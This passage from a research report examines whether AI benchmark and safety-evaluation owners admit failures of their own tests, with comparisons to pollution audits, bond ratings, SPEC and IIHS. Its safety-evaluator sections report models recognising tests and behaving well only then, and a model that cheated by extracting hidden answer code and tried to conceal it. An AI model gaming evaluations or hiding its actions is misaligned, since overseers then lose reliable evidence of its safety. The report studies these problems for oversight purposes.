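| Humanity's Last Exam: wrong answers | Scale AI's data sales; its partner is a nonprofit | FutureHouse, July 2025 | Its own estimates, then a refined version by October 2026 | About 15 months for the refined version |
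| ARC-AGI-2: overfitting | Donations | ARC Prize, January 2026 | Published the warning itself | None |
| ARC-AGI-3: score depends on the harness | Donations | ARC Prize, September 2026 | Reports both scores | None |

Owners that did not depend on selling their tests were the most forthcoming, which fits the view that income discourages disclosure. But Arena is a poor example, because it gave its most defensive answer in the spring of 2025, months before it had anything to sell. It was becoming a company at the time, so the prospect of income may have mattered. Its organisers may also have thought that the critics had made mistakes, and the critics had made some.

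The kind of fault explains the differences at least as well. Everyone could see that Tier 4's scores were near the top, the news reflected well on OpenAI, and Epoch AI confirmed it within days. Wrong answers took much longer to find and fix, whether the test's owner was largely grant-funded or a data company. Arena's case was a dispute over whether its rules were a fault, and an owner that believes its rules are fair sees no fault to report.

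Having a replacement test probably also made owners more candid. Epoch AI had new sets of unsolved problems, and ARC Prize was always working on another version, while Arena had only one leaderboard that mattered. But the two most candid owners also had the least income at stake, so these cases don't show how much of their candor was due to funding and how much to having a replacement.

Four tests are too few to establish a pattern, and these four were included because they are famous. Famous tests attract more audits, so their owners can hide faults less easily than the owners of obscure tests. The four also differ in age, size, secrecy and how hard their answers are to check. A fairer comparison would track one kind of fault, such as wrong answer keys, across many tests with different funding, including obscure ones.

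## What paid safety evaluators say when their tests fail

Safety evaluators look for dangerous abilities or behaviour in AI models, and developers may rely on their findings when deciding whether to release a model. In many of their tests, finding nothing is the good result, so a test that has stopped working can give the same result as a working test of a safe model. Apollo Research earns money from such tests, while METR takes no fees but needs developers' permission to test unreleased models.

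### Models that recognise a test

An evaluator might invent a company, assign the model a job there and give it an easy chance to switch off a monitoring program. The model passes if it leaves the program alone. But invented scenarios contain signs that they are tests, such as a suspiciously easy chance to misbehave. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. A model with this awareness may behave well only when its situation looks like a test.

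Suppose a safe model never misbehaves, while an unsafe one misbehaves in 10% of the tempting situations it believes are real and in none that it recognises as tests. An evaluator puts the chance that the model is unsafe at 10% and runs 50 scenarios. If an unsafe model recognises each scenario as a test with probability *r*, independently of the others, it passes all 50 with probability (1 − 0.1 × (1 − r))^50.

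| Share of tests recognised | Chance that an unsafe model passes all 50 | Chance that a model that passed is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 60.5% | 6.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

In the bottom row, the evaluator learns nothing from 50 clean results. Running more scenarios helps in the row above, where an unsafe model would pass all 500 less than 1% of the time. Running more doesn't help if all the scenarios share a giveaway, because the model can recognise every one as a test.

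Training can cause a similar problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that developers report scores on tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend). It is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game those tests.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo encountered evaluation awareness when testing early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic gave it on January 24 and 26, 2026. According to a statement Apollo co-wrote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, preliminary tests found no "egregious misalignment", but the model often said it was being tested. Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time. It therefore gave no formal assessment, and the statement warns readers not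 to draw any conclusion from the work, good or bad, about the model's alignment.

Without that last sentence, a reader could easily have mistaken the absence of egregious misalignment for a pass. Anthropic also called the work inconclusive. It released the model in February without waiting for the further experiments, so Apollo's admission did not delay the launch.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of the same model over three working days and did report a result. The model never sabotaged AI safety research in the institute's tasks. The institute warned that evaluation awareness complicated this finding, and measured the problem in three ways:

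| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested much less often than the older models did, yet it was better at identifying tests when the institute asked. An evaluator who counted only the model's remarks would have thought the problem was shrinking. The 80% figure is the easiest to interpret, because guessing would give 50%. The institute didn't report how often the model mistook real conversations for tests, so part of the rise to 45.5% could come from a greater tendency to call any conversation a test.

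Apollo and the institute also disagreed about how often the model mentioned being tested, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the scenarios. Like the institute, Anthropic found that the model often recognised tests without mentioning it. Anthropic also reran some of its audits while suppressing the model's internal representations of being in a test. An evaluator that can only send prompts to a model cannot do this, so access to a model's inner workings affects which failed tests an evaluator can repair.

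### METR's tasks become too easy

METR has had trouble with its best-known measure of ability, the time horizon. It times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from how long the task takes the experts. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%. When a model can do nearly all the tasks, that length is longer than most of the tasks in the set, and small changes in the method change the estimate a lot.

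In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR (2026) reported that by March, results were already becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as the tasks became saturated. It had also just corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. The correction cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less, which slightly weakened METR's best-known finding, that time horizons have grown quickly.

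On 8 May, just over three months after the refresh, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The same day, it posted a notice there that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". METR kept using the tasks, so the notice is a caveat rather than a deprecation, but it gave an exact limit and appeared where people look up the scores.

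Developers' own tests were also reaching their limits. Anthropic could easily rule out a dangerous level of research ability in models that scored below certain thresholds, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them, according to its system card. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its staff's impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. In May METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, METR criticised the sample size and framing of a survey about use of the model. When a test can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, developers tend to rely on opinion instead, and an outside evaluator may be able to check only the quality of their argument.

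### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had a harder decision the following month, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before publishing a report on 26 June. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its standard set-up. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates, which depend on how it treats such attempts:

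| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper bound of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It could have published only the first number, which came from its usual method and fell below the 16-hour limit, and few readers would have suspected a problem.

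METR still reached a conclusion about risk. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research, or that it reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, so after its own test failed, its verdict relied more on figures from the company it was judging. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published 13 days after METR's report, made the stronger claim that the model was below High, a lower threshold than Critical.

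The report also describes misbehaviour by the model, such as attempts to conceal what it had done. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared this, because OpenAI would then probably notice worse behaviour too. METR warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection. A regulator who compared reports on the two models without knowing this would probably prefer the more worrying one.

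### Who decides what the public reads

METR's agreements with developers have differed a good deal, even within one year:

| Work | What the developer could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Report on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Review and approve the report | No change to conclusions or tone |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, covering February and March 2026 | Redact its own information, or withdraw | Four companies took part; some supporting details came out |
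| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions, some minor changes |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |

OpenAI's right of approval came with a non-disclosure agreement. METR had worked under the same terms when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. For Sol, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers this and warned them not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

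Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and none could veto the public report. But any participant could leave without explanation at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company started and then left. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, which it admits was a subjective decision.

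METR also admits that it depends on good relations with developers, and that this affected both the exit option and how hard it resisted redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it called "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR made these decisions while it needed the companies' cooperation, and nobody outside can check how weak the claims were, though most editors would cut a claim that fit this description.

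A developer can also refuse the next request for access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 published reports on models, from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with a developer. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models. METR can test any model after release without asking, but by then the developer has already decided to release it. METR would also lose access to material such as Sol's raw reasoning, which OpenAI supplied for the evaluation.

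In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promised stronger arrangements, under which a METR team would get "employee-like access" and METR would publish its results. Evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared five days later, still under the older terms. Anthropic had a veto over it but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

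### The redacted assessment of Anthropic

Greater access came with heavier redaction. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help other AI developers move faster.

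That is a reasonable concern, particularly in a report about what makes AI research faster. It is also a commercial concern, because the other developers compete with Anthropic. A reader who cannot see the redacted text cannot tell whether the redaction protects a trade secret or prevents embarrassment.

METR had the right to say that Anthropic had used its powers to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better for readers than the contract that barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI as FrontierMath's sponsor. Still, some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read it differently, but nobody without access can check.

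The redactions did not prevent criticism. The same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models had been low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also reported every redaction that mattered to this judgement.

### Professional norms or selective publication

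These cases may show that professional norms outweigh money. Apollo could have reported only that it found nothing egregious and let readers take that as reassurance. METR published a limit on its best-known measure, corrected an error that had made recent progress look faster, and told readers how much power OpenAI had over its report. Evaluators often care deeply about AI risk, and a misleading clean result would defeat their purpose.

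But these cases are a weak test of whether norms can outweigh money, because neither the evaluators nor the developers had much to lose from candour. METR takes no fees, and a shortage of hard tasks gives donors a reason to pay for new ones. Apollo's statement likewise makes a case for further experiments. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 without Apollo's verdict, and METR still gave OpenAI a favourable conclusion about Sol's most serious risks. A much stronger test would be a case where an evaluator depended on a developer's fees and announced a failed test when doing so would delay a launch, but none of these cases meets those conditions.

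The other interpretation is that only the candid cases are published. Suppose safety tests fail in 20 evaluations, and evaluators or developers keep 17 of the failures quiet. The public would hear only about the three in which the evaluator was candid, and evaluators would look as honest as if all 20 had been disclosed. Published reports alone cannot show what share of failures evaluators disclose, because nobody knows the total.

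Failed evaluations could easily go unpublished. METR (2026) restricts information about non-public models, including which developer it is working with, to the researchers directly involved, who discuss it only by codename, so other METR staff may not know that an evaluation took place. METR warns on its time-horizon page that the results are not a complete record, and in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without an estimate. It attributes these gaps to limited capacity, which is plausible because each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. But its policy is to publish once a model is public and METR has an estimate that it "can stand behind", and an evaluator could follow that policy without ever mentioning a failed measurement. The Sol report disclosed more than the policy requires.

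To decide between the two interpretations, somebody would need a record of every evaluation, opened on the day the developer grants access and before anyone knows the result. Each entry would have to include:

- the model, the developer and any payment
- the question and the planned tests
- whether the tests gave a usable answer and, if they did not, why
- who ended the work, and whether they had seen any results by then
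- what the evaluator published, when, and what the developer removed

Evaluators could protect launch plans by releasing the entries a year late. They could instead give the entries to an outside body, perhaps one that accredits evaluators, which would publish only the totals.

If evaluators have a strong norm of disclosing failed tests, nearly all the failures in the record should have led to a public statement, regardless of who paid or how the failure affected the launch. If publication is selective, statements should be missing mostly where a failure would have delayed a release, and developers should have withdrawn more often after bad early results than after good ones. Suppose paid evaluators had disclosed 12 of 40 failures and unpaid ones 36 of 40. Payment could explain the difference, but so could stricter confidentiality terms in paid contracts, and only a comparison of evaluations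 with similar terms could separate the two. It also matters why each report is missing, since the evaluator may have run out of staff or the customer may have withdrawn.

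## Evidence from auditing, credit rating and other testing industries

Too few AI evaluations are public to show whether a tester reports differently when somebody else pays. Pollution audits and bond ratings offer better evidence, because researchers could compare similar cases under different payment rules. But the research on both covers what testers report about their customers, not whether they admit faults in their own tests. The nearest parallels for admitting faults are SPEC, which owns tests of computer processors, and IIHS, which crash-tests cars. Their histories are weaker evidence about the effect of money because they have no comparison group.

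### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit three times and measure the factory's air and water pollution. Auditors can lose their certification for filing false reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A full set of measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors had presumably not taken all the readings.

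Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that came under this type of audit. They randomly chose 233 plants for new rules, which lasted two years, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

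1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

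Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants still audited under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty in the two groups.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles at 75–100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as legal, all pollutants | 28.8% | 5.4% |

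Under the old rules, auditors reported particle readings just under the limit at most plants, but 59% of the repeat readings were over it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

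About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than plants under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where pollution was over ten times the limit. The size of the average reduction also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

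The experiment does not show which of the four changes made auditors more honest, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Auditors might have told the truth because plants could no longer dismiss them, because a college might repeat their readings, or because they did not want to lose a well-paid job. Testing every combination of the four changes would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, and groups that small would not have given clear answers.

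Duflo and colleagues also doubted that some of the parts would work alone. If a central fund paid but plants still chose their auditors, plants would look for lenient ones. If the fee rose but nobody checked the readings, auditors could keep the extra money and go on inventing figures.

Two findings suggest that checking and rewards for accuracy had effects of their own. At the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a recent repeat visit to one of their clients. Neither finding comes from random assignment, and something else may have changed at the same time. The Gujarat results therefore don't show that paying AI testers from a common fund would be enough.

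The closest AI equivalent to these auditors is a paid safety evaluator such as Apollo Research. Randomly assigning evaluators to developers would be harder than assigning auditors to the plants, which were under a court order to buy audits and had 42 audit firms available in the first year. Few organisations can evaluate a leading AI model for dangerous behaviour, and a developer can usually refuse to work with them. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better when an auditor has to study a client's affairs.

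Repeat measurement is easier to copy, but an AI test would have to be checked with new materials. The colleges could use the same equipment and procedures as the auditors because the equipment worked and only the auditors were unreliable. An AI test can be faulty even if everyone involved is honest. If someone reran the bookkeeping test with the same wrong answer key, they would get the same wrong score. A useful check would need new answers from independent accountants, or new questions that models could not have seen. Even then, the truth may be less clear than a pollution reading, as the disagreements between experts over Humanity's Last Exam showed.

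### Bond ratings after 1974

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors once paid to read the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) made the same change in July 1974. For four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors still paid S&P.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors still paid S&P, it gave lower ratings than Moody's did. After S&P started charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in the bonds cannot explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

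S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees, where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, or lower credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain from a better rating. S&P might still have moved closer to Moody's for an unrelated reason, such as a change in its methods, but a general change would probably have affected other bonds as well.

The effect was modest. In a summary of the research, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category and the rest staying the same. This lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year at 1974 prices.

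A higher rating can still be accurate. An issuer with a contract may give the agency confidential information, and some of it will be good news. The comparison shows that ratings rose, but only a check against later defaults would show whether they became less accurate.

Several papers cited in *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of ratings from 1997 to 2007, found that issuer-pays affected ratings. The study also describes the usual defence of issuer-pays, that an agency would not risk investors' trust for any single fee. Sacra defends Arena with the same argument, and the bond evidence is a reason not to rely on that argument alone.

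Charging the readers of ratings doesn't remove the conflict of interest either, because an investor who already owns a bond wants its rating to stay high. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that raters working for investors tend to favour their clients' positions. This bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the result. A company that has just built its product on one AI model might similarly prefer a ranking that confirms its choice, though it would also want to know if the model was about to fail.

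AI scores leave less room for this kind of leniency, because a program usually does the grading and cannot round up a favoured model's score. But the vendor still chooses which tests to include, when to drop one, and how to treat cheating. The treatment of cheating alone changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol more than twentyfold, a much larger effect than a fifth of a rating category.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the rise in ratings to the bargaining power that issuers gained when they started paying. S&P could collect fees from many issuers, but an AI evaluator may depend on three or four developers, so each would have more power over it than a typical bond issuer had over S&P.

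Defaults eventually expose a bad bond rating, although this can take years. An AI developer may replace a model within months, so by the time customers learn that the model's score was misleading, the vendor may be selling a different test. This leaves less time for the misleading score to hurt the vendor's reputation. Wrong answer keys are an exception, because anyone with access to the questions can show the error immediately.

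### SPEC and processor benchmarks

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, or SPEC, is a nonprofit founded in 1988. Its best-known product, SPEC CPU, measures how fast a computer runs a set of real programs, and manufacturers advertise the scores. Companies whose products SPEC tests also fund it and help run it. According to SPEC (2026), it has more than 120 members, and the committee for SPEC CPU includes Intel, AMD, Arm and NVIDIA. Membership of the group responsible for these tests costs $9,500 a year, plus $2,500 to join. SPEC also sells the tests, charging $3,000 for the 2026 version.

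SPEC has replaced this test six times since 1989. The table, based on SPEC's own history and its retirement notices, covers the four most recently retired versions.

| Version | Released | Replaced or retired | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU 95 | August 1995 | December 1999 | 4 years |
| CPU 2000 | December 1999 | February 2007 | 7 years |
| CPU 2006 | 2006 | January 2018 | 11 years |
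| CPU 2017 | June 2017 | November 2026 | 9 years |

SPEC's latest change, from CPU 2017 to CPU 2026, followed a published timetable. Three months after announcing the new version, SPEC would accept scores on the old one for its website only if they came with a score on the new one. After six months, it would stop accepting them. SPEC retired CPU 2017 on 17 November 2026. It still sells the old version for $1,000, without technical support, but anyone who publishes a new score on it must state clearly that the test is retired. In its fair-use rules, SPEC (2026) also forbids direct comparisons between scores on different versions. People may draw long-term trends using computers measured on both, provided they make clear that the result is approximate.

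This comes close to the deprecation notice that San Joaquin and colleagues want for AI tests, and SPEC issues it without outside pressure. SPEC also has a replacement to sell when it retires a test, which supports the argument that vendors give up old tests readily when they have new ones. But it retires tests because computers and software have changed, which is much easier to announce than that a test gave wrong results.

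In February 2024, SPEC faced a problem with Intel's compiler, the software that translates a SPEC program's source code into instructions for the processor. The compiler used advance knowledge of one SPEC program and its data to make that program run faster, in a way that was unlikely to help other software. SPEC added a note to the affected results. Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* puts the number of affected results at over 2,600, and TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* attributes the discovery to an internal SPEC audit.

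The press called the results invalid, but SPEC's wording was milder. In its note, which ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reproduces, SPEC says it will no longer publish results that use the optimisation and that the old ones remain "for historical reference". The affected program was one of ten in its part of the test. SPEC combines the ten with a geometric mean, so if the optimisation had raised the score on that program by 50%, the overall score would have risen by about 4%, a small increase that could still reverse the order of two similar servers. ServeTheHome checked about 100 results, and those from a 2023 version of the compiler did not carry the note. Intel had therefore probably stopped using the optimisation before SPEC acted, and buyers had relied on some inflated scores in the meantime.

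SPEC acted against Intel, one of its paying members, which is evidence that testers sometimes offend the companies that fund them. But Intel's competitors also fund SPEC and had reason to want the rule enforced. They all pay the same dues, so SPEC could survive losing Intel's. Arena seems to have started with a few large customers, so losing one could hurt it far more. An AI test funded equally by many competing developers would be more like SPEC.

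SPEC's members can also check one another. SPEC employs no independent auditor for these tests and assumes that the people who run them are honest. But if a company publishes a score, any member can demand the full record. The company must supply it within ten working days, and it then becomes public.

The 2026 rules also set out how to decide whether an optimisation is aimed only at the test. A company can defend an optimisation by showing, for example, that it speeds up an independently written, real program by more than 1.75%, comparing ten runs with it on and ten with it off. AI developers can't offer such a clean comparison, because they can't simply switch off what a model learned from a leaked answer. They can check whether the model does worse on new questions, but a lower score may just mean that those questions are harder.

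Speed tests such as SPEC CPU also age differently from AI tests. SPEC CPU has no maximum score, so it cannot saturate, but its programs become too small or too unlike current software. For example, SPEC raised the memory that some parts of the test use from 16 to 64 gigabytes in the 2026 version. The test ages slowly enough to allow a six-month transition, which took up about 5% of CPU 2017's life. Epoch AI declared FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated after only 14 months, so a six-month transition would have taken up more than 40% of its life.

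SPEC's rules on retired tests would be hard to enforce for many AI tests. SPEC CPU users accept a licence that binds them to the rules, but anyone can quote a score from a public AI leaderboard without agreeing to any rules.

### IIHS and crash tests

American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings from "poor" to "good". Insurers don't sell cars, and they pay when people are hurt in crashes, so they gain from a test that identifies safe cars. IIHS buys the cars from dealers. According to The Drive's *Tougher IIHS Tests Cut Top Safety Award Winners in Half for 2023*, a manufacturer can get a car tested sooner by reimbursing IIHS for it. This ties IIHS to manufacturers much less than a fee for the rating would.

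IIHS has repeatedly made its tests harder or added new ones after most cars did well:

| Test | Introduced | When nearly all new cars did well | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front, moderate overlap | 1995 | About 2014 | A version that emphasises back-seat safety, 2022 |
| Side | 2003 | By 2021 | A version with a heavier barrier, 2021 |
| Front, small overlap, driver's side | 2012 | Soon after launch, for most cars | Passenger-side ratings, 2017 |

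Automotive Fleet recounts that most cars earned a poor rating when IIHS introduced its side test. By 2021, virtually all earned a good rating. IIHS suspended its test of automatic braking behind other vehicles, explaining that virtually all new cars met the requirements. It introduced a harder version in 2025.

CleanTechnica's *Latest IIHS Crash Test Ratings Have a Few Surprises* (2023) reports that the number of models with an IIHS safety award fell from 101 to 48 when IIHS raised its requirements for 2023. IIHS could do this without losing customers, since the manufacturers were not paying for the awards. It tightened the requirements again for 2026 by requiring a good rating in the newer front test for both awards.

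IIHS is independent of carmakers and has no sales to protect, but it was still slow to update a test that had become much less useful. InsuranceNewsNet's *IIHS challenges automakers with tougher TOP SAFETY PICK award criteria*, which covers the 2024 awards, states that virtually every car had earned a good rating in the original front test for the past decade. IIHS updated that test only in 2022, so for about eight years the test was of little use to buyers comparing new cars. The delay did less harm than it might have, because IIHS had added the small-overlap test in 2012 and based its awards on several tests. Artificial Analysis gets similar protection by combining tests in an index.

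The small-overlap test also had a problem resembling gameability. Manufacturers strengthened the driver's side, the side IIHS tested, and most cars soon earned good ratings. IIHS's *About our tests* describes how its own research crashes then showed that the improvements did not always extend to the passenger's side. IIHS began rating that side as well in 2017, five years after launching the first test. An AI test owner can run a similar check by giving models slightly altered tasks that do not count towards the ranking. If scores drop sharply, developers have probably prepared for the test itself.

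An old crash test can still help people choose a used car. HLDI, a research institute affiliated with IIHS, found that by 2018 only 64% of registered vehicles had a good rating in the original front test. The rest were rated lower or not at all. A company choosing between cheap AI models is in a similar position when it uses a test that no longer separates the leading models.

Cars improve slowly compared with AI models. The side test took up to 18 years to go from mostly poor ratings to almost entirely good ones, which gave IIHS ample time to design a successor. IIHS also has a different audience, since millions of car buyers can look up its ratings for free. Insurers pay for the testing because safer cars should reduce their claims. None of the AI test vendors described earlier is funded mainly by those who bear the losses when a model fails.

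The greatest difference is that researchers can check whether cars with good IIHS ratings protect people better, because insurers and public authorities record crashes and injuries. IIHS (2025) reports that neck injuries in rear-impact crashes were 15% less common in vehicles with good head restraints than in those with poor ones. Injuries that needed at least three months of treatment were 35% less common. So when nearly every car passed, IIHS had evidence that cars had become safer and not just better at the test.

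AI test owners rarely have such records. The nearest equivalent is METR's study in which software maintainers reviewed code that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Companies that use AI models have much more such evidence in their logs of accepted, corrected and discarded work, but test owners cannot see those logs unless the companies share them.

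## Contracts and rewards for declaring a test obsolete

In the Gujarat experiment, new rules on payment and checking made auditors more honest about other people's factories. Payment terms could also give a vendor a reason to report faults in its own test. Other industries already use some mechanisms that might do this, but AI test vendors have tried only a few.

The case of the bookkeeping vendor with the faulty answer key shows what each mechanism would change. The vendor earns $3.0 million if it stays silent and $0.5 million if it discloses the fault. If it stays silent and is exposed, it still earns the $3.0 million but loses $8 million, so staying silent is more profitable on average when the chance of exposure is below 31%.

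### A fee for retiring a failed test

A retirement fee is a fixed sum that a funder pays a test's owner for proving that the test has failed and telling people to stop using it. Large customers could write the fee into their contracts, or AI developers could pay for it through a common fund. No AI test vendor appears to have tried this proposal.

A $1 million fee raises the value of disclosure to $1.5 million. Silence is worth 3.0 − 8*q* million dollars, where *q* is the chance of exposure, so the vendor does better to disclose when *q* is above 1.5/8, or about 19%. A vendor whose test is public faces a 42% chance of exposure and would have disclosed the fault without the fee, so the funder gains little by paying it. If the test is secret, the chance is only 7%, and the vendor does better to stay silent unless the fee exceeds $1.94 million.

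The fee is even less effective at getting a vendor to look for faults. With the earlier audit figures, a $1 million fee raises the value of auditing and disclosing any fault from $1.80 million to $2.20 million. Never auditing is worth $2.66 million for the public test and $2.94 million for the secret one. The fee would have to be about $2.2 million to change the vendor's choice for the public test, and about $2.9 million for the secret one. Any fee above $2.5 million makes a failed test more profitable than a sound one, so a fee alone cannot safely get the vendor of the secret test to audit it.

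Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, model a similar problem inside companies, where an employee learns privately that a project will probably fail. The best contract pays the employee most if the project succeeds and least if it fails without warning. An employee who warns early gets an amount in between, as a vendor would with a retirement fee.

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) similarly recommends tolerating or even rewarding early failure while rewarding long-term success. One way to do this is a golden parachute, a payment to a manager who loses the job. A laboratory experiment, *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, supports the idea. Participants had to find the best location for a lemonade stand, and 80% of those whose contract tolerated early failure found it, compared with 60% on a fixed wage and 40% on ordinary performance pay, according to InformationWeek's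 *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*. The experiment measured willingness to try new things, so it is only indirect evidence about admitting faults.

### How the fee could reward bad tests

Paying a vendor a fee when it discloses that its test has failed reduces its loss from failure, so it has less reason to build a sound test. Suppose careful work costs an extra $0.6 million and raises the chance that the bookkeeping test is sound from 60% to 90%. Without a fee, a sound test earns the vendor $2.5 million more than a disclosed failure. Careful work is then worth 30% of $2.5 million, or $0.75 million, so the vendor does it. A $1 million fee cuts the difference to $1.5 million and the value of careful work to $0.45 million, which is less than it costs, so the vendor does better to skip it. The same is true of any fee above $0.5 million.

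This calculation assumes that the vendor would have disclosed a fault without the fee, as it would for the public test. If the test is secret, the vendor hides the fault and expects to earn $2.44 million from the bad test. Careful work is then worth only about $0.17 million to the vendor, with or without the $1 million fee. The fee therefore does the most harm to tests whose faults outsiders were likely to find anyway.

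Levitt and Snyder found the same conflict between encouraging early warnings and encouraging effort. An employer who cancels a project after a warning never learns whether it would have succeeded, and so has less evidence of how hard the employee worked. To restore the incentive to work hard, the employer must also pay more for success. In the bookkeeping example, a bonus of just over $0.5 million for passing a later audit would make careful work worthwhile again, but the funder would be paying for both success and failure.

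A vendor could also exploit the fee deliberately:

- **Careless tests.** If a poor test costs $0.2 million to write, retiring four of them in a year would bring in $3.2 million after costs, more than one sound test earns.
- **Premature retirement.** Once a sound test has less than $1 million of income left, the vendor gains by finding a reason to retire it.
- **Sabotage.** The vendor could leak its own questions and then report the contamination.

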